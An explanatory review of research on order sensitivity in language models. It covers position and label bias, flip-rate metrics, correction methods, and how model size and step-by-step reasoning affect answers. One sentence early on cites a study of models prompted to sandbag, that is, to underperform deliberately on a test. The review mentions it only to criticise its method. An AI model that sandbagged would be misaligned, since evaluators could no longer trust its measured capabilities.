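# Whether scale, preference tuning and chain-of-thought reasoning reduce order sensitivity in language models

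## What is order sensitivity in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People also use these models to choose between options, for example to answer exam questions or judge which of two acts is worse. Order sensitivity is a change in the content a model chooses when only the presentation of the options changes.

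An order-sensitive model may answer "lying to a friend" when asked "Which is worse, lying to a friend or breaking a promise?", but "breaking a promise" when the two acts are swapped. Either answer alone could pass for a moral view, but together they show that the model picks whichever act comes first. This pattern is an artifact, meaning that it comes from the form of the question rather than its content.

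Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran a test of this kind on five widely used models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. In each prompt, the model read two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, numbered 1 and 2, and had to give the number of the worse one. Each pair set one moral principle against another, such as physical care against loyalty, and appeared in both orders. The pairs fell into six groups by severity, giving thirty combinations of model and group. In 26 of the thirty, the two orders led to different outcomes, either a different ranking of the principles or circular choices that allowed no ranking. Human moral judgments also shift with the order of the cases, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models shift more.

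### Position, label and polarity

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its position, such as first or last. A model biased toward the first option condemns lying when lying comes first and promise-breaking when promise-breaking comes first. Label bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its symbol, so the model answers "A" whichever act is labeled A. Polarity bias is a tendency to give the same answer to a question and its reversed form. For example, the model answers "yes" to both "Do you approve of breaking this promise?" and "Do you oppose breaking this promise?", although a yes to one should mean a no to the other.

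In an ordinary multiple-choice question, A always comes first, so position bias and label bias are indistinguishable. The table shows which act each of two hypothetical models would pick as worse. One model favors only the first position, and the other favors only the letter A.

| Layout, from top to bottom | Model drawn to the first place | Model drawn to the letter A |
|---|---|---|
| A. lying, B. breaking a promise | lying | lying |
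| A. breaking a promise, B. lying | breaking a promise | breaking a promise |
| B. lying, A. breaking a promise | lying | breaking a promise |
| B. breaking a promise, A. lying | breaking a promise | lying |

An ordinary test always puts A on top, so a model that favors a letter and a model that favors a position behave identically. They behave differently when the letters are moved from their usual places. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a study of models instructed to underperform on a test, has this limitation. The experiment moved the options but kept the letters in place, so its results are equally consistent with a pull toward a letter and a pull toward a position.

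Two earlier groups separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, and they reached different conclusions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured how much a model's accuracy varies with the letter of the right answer. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the spread was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, and 1.0 when they removed the letters. They concluded that label bias, which they call token bias, is a primary cause of the variation, and that position bias exists but varies irregularly from model to model.

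Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, used a different design. In one condition they reversed the letters but left the options in place, and in another they reversed the printed order but let each option keep its letter. Across three commercial models and six sets of questions, reversing the printed order changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. One of the three models was a later version of the same gpt-3.5-turbo. The disagreement may be partly due to method, since a model without letters has to write out the whole option, which is a different task from naming a letter. Neither result supports a general rule about which bias is larger.

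Yes/no questions have their own confound. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a "yes" combines the verdict on the act, the word itself, and the word's position in the list of permitted answers. If reversing the question changes the outcome, any of these may be responsible. Huang varied them independently in ten frontier models, run in 23 configurations, and every configuration showed at least one measurable bias unrelated to the moral dilemma.

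### Direct answers and near-ties

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. A direct answer is one the model gives without writing any reasoning first. If the prompt allows only "1" or "2", the answer is a single token, and researchers can read the two probabilities without having the model write anything. Wasson and colleagues did this and found that, in every model, the two numerals together accounted for more than 98% of the probability on average.

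Everything in the prompt affects those probabilities, including the letters and the layout. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of the alternative. Let *s* be the model's stance, meaning its leaning toward "lying is worse" once the effects of form average out, and let *b* be a push toward whichever option comes first. Suppose, as a simplification, that the two add up. The log-odds for lying are then *s* + *b* when lying comes first and *s* − *b* when it comes second, so the more probable answer changes with the order exactly when *b* is larger than *s* in absolute value.

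With *s* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, lying gets a probability of 67% when listed first and 43% when listed second, so the reported verdict flips. With *s* = 3 and the same *b*, the probabilities are 97% and 92%, so the verdict stays the same and someone who looks only at verdicts would miss the push. Zheng and colleagues base their correction method on a similar assumption. They treat the observed probability as the product of a prior preference for the letter and a belief about the content, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

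A near-tie is a question on which *s* is so small that a modest *b* can decide the answer. If this picture is right, flips should cluster in near-ties, and they do. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of openly available models on multiple-choice questions, with the options in every rotation. It compared the gap between the two leading options, in the original order, for questions that later flipped and questions that did not. When one question of each kind was picked at random, the one that flipped had the smaller gap about 85% of the time in the median case. The pattern held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order. The paper leaves open whether the model's uncertainty causes the flips or only accompanies them.

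The extreme case is a question with no content at all. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built a thousand questions out of random words, gave each four random answers, and marked one as correct at random. Guessing would score 25%, but with the usual lettered options all thirteen models averaged at least 40%, and some passed 95%. The prompts opened with five worked examples, and when the researchers moved the "correct" answer in the test question, they moved it in the examples too, so the models had a pattern to follow and nothing else to go on. When the researchers replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, several models fell back to near chance. The bias came from the examples as much as from the letters, but it shows how readily models rely on a question's format when its content gives them no basis for an answer.

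### How the problem came to notice

The finding that drew attention to the subject came in August 2023. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. Knowing the right answers, they looked for the reorderings that helped each model most and those that hurt it most, and took the difference in accuracy. The gaps ran from about 13 to 75 percentage points. Both ends of the range come from the same logical puzzles: GPT-4, which solved 92.3% of them in the original order, had a gap of 13.1 points, while InstructGPT, at 64.0%, could fall by 39.4 points or gain 34.7. (*Option-Order Randomisation* cites the 2024 version of the work for a range of 13–85%.)

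These numbers measure the gap between the best and worst orderings that someone with the answer key can find. An ordinary reshuffle would change a score far less. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's explanation has lasted better than the numbers. They conjectured that a model changes its answer when it is uncertain between its top two or three options and a preference for certain positions decides between them. They had no access to the models' probabilities, so they asked the models whether more than one choice could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. The probability gaps in Ok and colleagues are a more direct test of the same idea.

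Zheng and colleagues followed within weeks with a study of twenty models. In their simplest test, they moved every correct answer to the same letter. The accuracy of llama-30B, an early open model, rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the answers were all at A and fell to 41.2% when they were all at D. With the answers at A, it scored higher than gpt-3.5-turbo, which was 14 points better on the unaltered test. All these systems are now several generations old, and later sections cover current ones.

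### What might shrink the effect

By the arithmetic above, a change to a model can reduce flips by strengthening its content-based preferences or by weakening the effect of form. The proposed remedies differ in which of these they could plausibly do.

Model size is the number of parameters, or weights, which are the values set by training. Capability is how well the model performs on tasks. The two usually rise together, though better training can make a small model more capable than an older large one. Increasing either could reduce order sensitivity, because a model that can identify the correct answer should have fewer near-ties. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models had markedly less position bias on multiple-choice questions with correct answers. It is much less clear that this holds for moral questions. Knowing more about lying and breaking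 promises need not make one clearly worse than the other, and a very capable model might reasonably rate them about equal. The near-tie would then remain, and the verdict would become steadier only if the order of the options had a weaker effect.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, which produces a base model. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's output need not be an attempt at a correct answer. Textbooks contain wrong answers that the next sentence corrects, so a base model might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then an explanation of why C is wrong. Such a model's leaning toward C could reflect how exam papers look on the web.

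Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, which might make its answers depend more on a question's content. Preference tuning then trains the model toward responses that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which, as *Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, human rankings of answers guide the further training. If people prefer careful and even-handed answers, this might also make the model steadier. But the procedure doesn't directly reward agreement between the two orders of a question. A typical training example contains one prompt, one preferred response and one rejected response, so a rater who sees the lying question in one order can't tell that the model would reverse its answer in the other.

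The remaining remedy is to let the model write out its reasoning, called a chain-of-thought, before it answers. The user can often obtain one by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A reasoning model produces a long chain-of-thought by default because its developers have trained it to, often by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming. The model predicts its answer partly from these written steps, so the choice no longer depends on a single token straight after the list of options. The model first writes about considerations such as friendship or trust, and then chooses.

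One hypothesis is that step-by-step reasoning removes order sensitivity by turning a weak preference into a strong one, so that the order of the options no longer affects the answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* supports this for questions with correct answers, finding that the step-by-step phrase reduced position bias in almost all the models it covered. Earlier, Zheng and colleagues saw little improvement with the same phrase on gpt-3.5-turbo.

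The rival hypothesis is post-hoc rationalization, in which the order has already determined the answer and the reasoning justifies it without mentioning the order. The same model generates the chain-of-thought from the same prompt, so the order can bias the first sentence, and each later sentence then builds on that one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility after an experiment with four small models on economic choices. When the prompt asked for an explanation before the choice, the estimated position bias grew in all four models and reversed direction in one. The choices also generally became more deterministic, so if the order still influences them, a near-tie would look like a strong preference.

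The two hypotheses predict different results on the lying question. If reasoning removes the artifact, the model should reach the same verdict in both orders, whatever it would have answered without reasoning. If reasoning only rationalizes, the model will write a persuasive case against lying in one order and an equally persuasive case against promise-breaking in the other. Both hypotheses could be true of the same model on different questions. A model can check its written steps when it does a sum, but it is not clear that it can do anything comparable when choosing between two wrongs.

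## How is order sensitivity measured, and when does a low score mislead?

A simple test for order sensitivity is to count how often a model answers A, B, C and D over a whole exam. A model that answers A 40% of the time may favor A, or it may know the answers and A is correct for 40% of the questions. Zheng and colleagues therefore rejected raw counts and measured how much accuracy varied across letters. That requires an answer key, which moral questions don't have.

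A balanced design avoids the problem by asking each question several times, so that every option appears equally often at every position. With four options, four rotations are enough (1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341), while the letters A to D stay in place. In an example from Ok and colleagues, Phi-3-mini, a small open model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off and answered A in all four rotations. A stood for "heat" in the original order and then for "electrical", "solar" and "light", so the model was right once and wrong three times. Because the letters never move, this design measures label bias and position bias together.

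### Flip rate and positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses different content when the options are reordered. The radiator question counts as a flip even though the letter stayed the same. Positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to the flipped questions are spread across the letters. With four options, an even spread would put 25% of those answers on each letter, and the skew is the standard deviation of the actual shares around 25%.

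Many published bias scores combine the flip rate with the positional skew. One of them, the pooled standard deviation, uses all the answers, including those to questions whose answers never flip. Ok and colleagues prove that in a balanced design this score equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew.

The proof is short. If a model always picks the same content, rotation carries that content through A, B, C and D once each, so a stable question adds exactly a quarter of its answers to each letter. Let *F* be the flip rate and *g* the share of the flipping questions' answers on a given letter. The share *f* of all answers on that letter is then

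*f* = (1 − *F*) × ¼ + *F* × *g*

and subtracting ¼ from both sides gives

*f* − ¼ = *F* × (*g* − ¼).

Each letter's deviation from an even share is *F* times its deviation among the flipping questions. The standard deviation is therefore also multiplied by *F*, which gives the identity.

The table applies it to two invented models. One flips on a fifth of the questions and always answers A on those. The other flips on four fifths of them and leans slightly toward A.

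| | Few flips, strong lean | Many flips, mild lean |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 80% |
| Letter shares on flipping questions (A/B/C/D) | 100/0/0/0% | 43.75/18.75/18.75/18.75% |
| Positional skew | 0.433 | 0.108 |
| Letter shares on all questions (A/B/C/D) | 40/20/20/20% | 40/20/20/20% |
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.087 | 0.087 |

The two models have identical overall letter counts, so no score computed from those counts alone can distinguish them. Yet order affects the answer to one question in five for one model and four in five for the other. Similarly, two real models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on questions about everyday physics and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on logic puzzles, have nearly the same pooled standard deviation, although one has a higher flip rate and the other a stronger skew.

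The identity is exact only when the design is balanced. When Ok and colleagues used four random orders for all questions, the pooled standard deviation typically differed from the product by about a sixth. The flip rate also depends on how many orders the researchers try. Among models that answered four-option questions in all 24 possible orders, the average flip rate was 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over the full set.

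Some studies also define the rate differently. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, count the share of pairs of orders that produce different answers. For the very small model Qwen3-0.6B, that share was 42%, although the model changed its answer at least once over eight orders on 77% of the questions. Wei and colleagues compare only the original order with its reverse. Flip rates are therefore comparable across studies only if the studies count the same thing.

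### What flips and skew depend on

Across Ok and colleagues' 41 models and 12 sets of questions with two, four or ten options, the flip rate tended to be lower when accuracy was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.95 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Positional skew had a correlation of only −0.33 with accuracy.

High accuracy by itself limits how many questions can flip, because only one option is correct and a question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer. A model with accuracy *A* on *N* questions, each asked in *K* rotations, gives *NK*(1 − *A*) wrong answers, so at most a share *K*(1 − *A*) of the questions can flip. With four options and four rotations, the limit is 20% at an accuracy of 95% and 4% at 99%.

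On four-option questions, this limit has no effect when accuracy is 75% or lower. The correlation in that range was still −0.88, so the limit can't fully explain why more accurate models flip less there. On two-option questions, the limit applied almost everywhere and could account for the entire correlation, so the evidence for a further reason comes from questions with more than two options.

Flips were also concentrated in near-ties, though a weak model can flip even when one option starts well ahead. The 85% figure from the earlier comparison of probability gaps (a median AUC of 0.85) rose to 91% for the most accurate third of the model and question-set combinations and fell to 78% for the least accurate third.

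Positional skew, by contrast, followed the letter prior, which is the model's preference for each letter regardless of the option it labels. Ok and colleagues estimated this prior on 5% of the questions and measured the skew on the rest. On four-option questions, the answers that flipped leaned toward the letters the prior favored. The median similarity between the skew and the prior was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction, and it fell to −0.10 when the researchers scrambled the prior's letters.

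### Two corrections and what each one changes

PriDe, the correction method of Zheng and colleagues, estimates the letter prior and corrects for it. The researchers ask the model a small sample of questions with the options in every rotation. For each question, they average each letter's log probability across the rotations. Each option appears once under each letter, so content contributes equally to all the averages, and any differences between them are preferences for letters. The researchers average these preferences over the sample to get the prior, then divide each letter's probability on the remaining questions by it.

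Wei and colleagues proposed reversal averaging. They ask a model the same question with the options in one order and in the reverse order, multiply the two probabilities that each option received, and choose the option with the largest product.

Ok and colleagues compared the two methods on questions with at least three options.

| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal averaging | PriDe, then reversal averaging |
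|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that stop flipping | – | 3.5% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Questions that start flipping | – | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Typical change in positional skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy gap between the best and worst letter for the correct answers | 16.7 points | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Change in accuracy | – | +0.5 points | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation | – | +0.3 points | +6.2 | +6.6 |

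The methods look about equally good when judged by the accuracy gap, but PriDe left the number of flips almost unchanged and mainly changed which letters the model chose when its answers flipped.

One possible reason that flips remain after PriDe is that it subtracts the same average push from every question, even though the push varies. In the lying question, *s* = 0.2. If the average push toward the first option is 0.5 but the push on this question is 0.9, the log-odds for lying are 1.1 when it comes first and −0.7 when it comes second. PriDe changes them to 0.6 and −0.2, so the verdict still flips. If the push on this question is only 0.1, the log-odds start at 0.3 and 0.1, and the verdict doesn't flip. PriDe changes them to −0.2 and 0.6, which creates a flip. Ok and colleagues did not determine how many of the remaining flips arise this way.

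PriDe has also failed on rating scales. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models rate texts on numbered scales, then reversed the numbering so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative". PriDe didn't reduce the number of ratings that changed, which is what one would expect of a method that mainly affects skew.

Reversal averaging has a different limitation. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so averaging the two orders cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. Averaging over more orders doesn't remove all sensitivity either. When Khan and colleagues averaged Qwen3-0.6B's probabilities over four rotations, the resulting answer differed on 19% of questions from the one they got by averaging over the four reversed rotations.

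A two-option question has only two orders, each the reverse of the other. Starting from either order gives the same product, so the answer cannot flip, however close the options are. Ok and colleagues left two-option questions out of this comparison for that reason. A study of moral comparisons that combines both orders will likewise find perfectly stable verdicts from any model, so researchers have to count flips before combining the orders.

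A model can also answer consistently and still be wrong. Reversal averaging raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with a fixed wrong answer by 6.2 points. About 39% of the flips it resolved ended on a wrong option, usually the one the model had already chosen most often. Not all of these were losses, because in 38% of them the model had been wrong in every rotation before the correction and had only switched between wrong answers.

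### Three ways a low score misleads

A low sensitivity score can mislead when a model answers nearly everything correctly, because few questions are left that could flip. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school admission exam before and after shuffling the options. On the official test, GPT-5 went from 98.7% to 97.4%, a difference of one question out of 77. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, leading models changed on 0.5–6.2% of items and small models on 25–30%. The paper concludes that the leading models' accuracy depends on content and is stable across orders. That is a fair conclusion for these questions, but it gives little information about how the same models behave on questions they find hard to decide.

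Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tried to find where such tests are informative. The study ran every possible order of the options on questions from five MMLU subjects, using one model from each of four developers and 24,000 calls. Position bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Results above that range varied too little to detect a pattern, while a general effect of processing load below it, with results declining from A to D, obscured the differences between subjects. All the leading models score above the range on standard MMLU, and Tamba argues that a null result there means "not measurable, not unbiased". These limits come from four models and probably depend on the number of questions, since a larger test can detect a smaller effect.

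Accuracy also complicates comparisons between models that are far from perfect accuracy. Khan and colleagues reduced the precision of Qwen3-0.6B's weights from 16 bits to 4, which cut its accuracy from 49% to 35% and raised the disagreement between orders from 42% to 64%. They then calculated how much disagreement to expect from a model of that accuracy whose errors fall at random. The observed disagreement was 5 points lower than expected, so the loss of accuracy was enough to explain the increase. It didn't explain the bias toward particular letters, because their measure of skew rose from 0.15 to 0.53, against an expected 0.06.

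A low score can mislead when opposite position biases cancel out. Suppose a model always picks the act listed first in 40% of moral comparisons, always picks the act listed second in another 40%, and picks the same act in either order in the remaining 20%. Overall, it picks the act listed first half the time, so its positional skew and pooled standard deviation are both zero, but its flip rate is 80%. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that a model whose answers never depend on order has no overall position bias, but that the converse doesn't always hold.

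The small models on the law exam may be an example of this. Shuffling changed their answers on up to 30% of items, but about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy barely moved. The paper attributes the changes to random responding. Position preferences that differ from question to question could produce the same balance. Only running the original order again would distinguish the two explanations.

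A low score can mislead when the test has too few near-ties. Suppose a model has a push of *b* = 0.5 toward the first option on every question. Reversing the options flips none of its answers if its leaning *s* is always below −1 or above 1, but flips half of them if *s* is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, so a moral test made of lopsided comparisons, such as murder against lateness, would make almost any model look steady.

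In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gives a similar warning about models that judge other models' answers. In a pilot test, swapping the two answers left the overall winner unchanged. But the answers came from models of clearly different quality, and Ayyagari notes that the test could have missed a position effect on closely matched pairs.

If researchers can read the model's probabilities, they can measure the push even when reordering the options doesn't change the answer. With *s* = 3 and *b* = 0.5, the log-odds for lying are 3.5 when it comes first and 2.5 when it comes second. Half the difference is the push, and the average is the leaning. The section on reversed moral questions describes a fit that separates susceptibility from decisiveness in a similar way.

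### The baseline for random variation

The arithmetic so far depends on a model always giving the same answer to the same prompt. It may not do so when software samples the answer from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model picks "lying" 80% of the time in both orders, so order has no effect. The probability that one of two samples is "lying" and the other isn't is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A researcher who samples one answer per order would therefore report a flip rate of 32%.

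The usual method is to run the same order twice and subtract the disagreement between those runs from the disagreement between orders. This baseline has to use as many draws as the comparison, because the chance of at least one disagreement rises with the number of draws, reaching 59% with four.

Even then, the flip rate is poor at detecting order effects. Suppose the model picks "lying" 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. Paired samples now disagree 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time, barely more than before. Repeating each order separately gives disagreement rates of 18% and 42%, or 30% on average. The 4-point excess is the square of the 20-point shift (0.2² = 0.04), and the same holds for any two such probabilities. The effect is much clearer if each question is asked many times in each order and the 90% is compared directly with the 70%.

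Commercial models can still give different answers to identical inputs when the temperature is set to zero, which tells the software to always take the most probable token. Ayyagari ran four such models as judges ten times on identical inputs at this setting. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the test. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari suspects that the changes come from how cloud services batch requests and round numerical values, but the study did not isolate a cause.

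This variation can account for much of what looks like order sensitivity in recent systems. Ok and colleagues gave three commercial models the same MMLU questions in four rotations and repeated the original order once.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Disagreement when repeating one order | Disagreement between two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
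| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

gpt-6-luna was the only model for which reordering changed clearly more answers than repetition. Its flip rate of 34.2% was about 4 points above the repetition baseline, so the flip rate alone would wrongly suggest a severe order effect.

Wang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for ten leading models, which rated 200 film-review sentences at a temperature of 0.7. Depending on the model, repeating the prompt changed 0–16% of the ratings, and reversing the numbering of the scale changed 9.5–21%. The difference between the two was statistically significant for six of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed a rating on repetition but changed 10.5% when the numbering was reversed. Wang and colleagues argue that noise hides a real effect in the other four models, because the reversal also changed those models' answers at temperature zero.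 This argument holds only if temperature zero removes all random variation, and Ayyagari's results cast doubt on that.

Random variation and order effects also need different remedies. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends repeated trials for the first and randomized positions for the second. A hundred repetitions in one order would estimate the 90% in the lying example precisely but would not reveal the 70%.

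The baseline matters especially for reasoning models because they generate long text before answering, usually with many random draws. Wang and colleagues switched reasoning off, but most of their models still generated some hidden text. The four models without a significant order effect generated the most, between 156 and 512 tokens per answer, and three of them had the highest disagreement between repeated runs. This association doesn't show that hidden text causes the variation, but it does mean that a study comparing direct answers with reasoned ones needs a repeat run for each.

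## Do larger models depend less on option order when a question has a correct answer?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made the first broad comparison of model sizes, with mixed results. They tested LLaMA and LLaMA-2, two families of open models in which the small and large versions learned from the same data. Models of different sizes within a family did not consistently favor the same letters, as they should if letter bias came straight from the data. Zheng and colleagues suggested that the bias comes from an interaction between the data, the number of parameters and other training choices.

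The strength of the bias changed more regularly with model size than its direction did. On MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer letters fell from 18.5 points in the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to 8.3 in the one with 65 billion. It fell from 23.0 in the smallest LLaMA-2 model to 4.1 in the largest. But it hardly changed in LLaMA-2-chat, the versions tuned for conversation, going from 13.5 at 7 billion parameters to 12.8 at 70 billion. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the figures for the four LLaMA models, from smallest to largest, were 9.9, 14.2, 4.6 and 8.8.

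### Moving the correct answer from A to D

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* extends the comparison to much larger models. The models of known size range from 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B) to 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4). For about 14,000 MMLU questions, the researchers put every correct answer at A, then at B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies. The letters always ran from A to D down the page, so the gap combines label bias and position bias.

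Each model answered under four prompts, with its thinking mode off. One asked for a direct answer, and one added "Let's think step by step". The other two were the same but began with five worked examples. The table gives the accuracy gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
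| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (size not public) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The paper concludes that increasing model size significantly reduces position bias. For direct answers, the table supports this mainly at the bottom of the size range, where Qwen3-1.7B has by far the largest gaps. Among the larger models, Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the gap of its smaller predecessor. Across the six models from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V4, the rank correlation between size and direct-answer gap is 0.03, so there is no trend. With the step-by-step prompt, the correlation is −0.75, which fits the conclusion, but it is based on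 only six models, whose gaps all lie between 1.5 and 5.0 points.

Part of the irregularity may come from measuring size by total parameters, which is a poor guide to how much computation goes into an answer. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas Qwen3-32B uses all of them. Qwen3-32B has a smaller gap than Qwen3-235B under three of the four prompts.

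With five worked examples before the question, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B. The examples also widened this gap for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2, but narrowed it for the other five models. The researchers took the examples from an earlier project and suspect that the correct letters in them may not be evenly spread. A model that copies the pattern would then favor the most common letter, much as the models did in the experiment with random words. The paper calls the examples' influence on the two largest models marginal, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is also very large, and its gap grew from 1.6 to 10.1 points.

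Asking for reasoning changed the gap more consistently than size did. The step-by-step phrase reduced the gap in six models, left it the same in GPT-5.2 and raised it in DeepSeek-V3.2. The average over the eight models fell from 8.0 points to about 3.5. Qwen3-1.7B had a smaller gap with the phrase than Qwen3-235B had without it, although the larger model has more than a hundred times as many parameters. The main exception is GPT-5.2, which had a gap of 8.1 points with worked reasoning examples, the largest of any model in that condition.

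The researchers also ran the two DeepSeek models with thinking mode on. Thinking made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across positions. DeepSeek-V4 was already nearly even, and its accuracy fell with thinking on, which the researchers attribute to overthinking simple questions. The paper describes thinking models as nearly immune to position bias. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two models by one developer, especially since their English gaps were already down to 3.4 and 1.5 points with the step-by-step phrase. It also doesn't address whether long reasoning introduces other biases, which the section on reasoning discusses.

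### Other languages and longer texts

The larger models' advantage was less consistent outside English. The researchers repeated the step-by-step test in four other languages, with 1,425 questions in each. These are the accuracy gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 |
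| Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 9.2 |

DeepSeek-V4 has the smallest average gap and Qwen3-1.7B the largest, which is consistent with size helping. But GPT-5.2 has a larger gap in Chinese than Qwen3-1.7B does, and Qwen3-32B's gap in Arabic is the largest in the table, though it does well in the other three languages. A model that is weaker in a language should have more near-ties there, which could explain generally wider gaps. That does not as easily explain why one language would be affected so much more than the others, and the paper does not explain these spikes.

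A related test in the same paper suggests that most of the benefit of scale comes from enlarging the smallest models. The models answered a question from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the researchers placed that document at five different positions. In English, moving it changed accuracy by up to 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B. For the other six models, the largest change was between 2.1 and 2.8 points.

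### Flips that the accuracy gap misses

A question contributes to the accuracy gap only if the model gets it right in one position and wrong in another, so the flip rate is at least as large as the gap. Qwen3-235B's gap of 12.1 points means that at least 12.1% of its answers changed between two positions. A small gap doesn't rule out a high flip rate, because opposite biases can cancel out.

Hanna and Feng (2026) show in *A, B, C, or Stable?* that a model can change many of its answers when the options are reordered while its accuracy barely changes. They gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions in all four rotations of the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on 22.5% of the questions, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions was only 0.42 points, which means its accuracy gap was at most about 1.2 points. By that measure, it would look steadier than any of the eight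 models in the first table did when answering directly. Some of its answer changes may be random variation between calls, but the accuracy gap would not reveal them whatever their cause.

The same doubt applies to the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its standard deviation across positions fell from 5.56 points to 0.81, so most of its bias toward particular positions disappeared. But its flip rate only went from 54.7% to 53.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and it still changed its answer on more than half the questions. The smaller gaps in the step-by-step columns could reflect fewer flips, a more even spread of flips, or both.

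### Shuffling a law exam

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* avoids some of this problem by counting changes on individual questions. It tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from ten past exams, first with the five options in their original order and then with them shuffled. Six were frontier models from 2025. The other two were small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which is about a hundred times larger.

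The count includes only answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, so it misses switches between two wrong options. The last column of the table shows the share of a model's errors, across both orders, that were on questions it got right in the other order.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Items that changed between right and wrong | Same answer in five unshuffled runs | Errors made in only one order |
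|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 92.8% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 0.7% | 93.7% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 1.1% | 91.7% | 26% |
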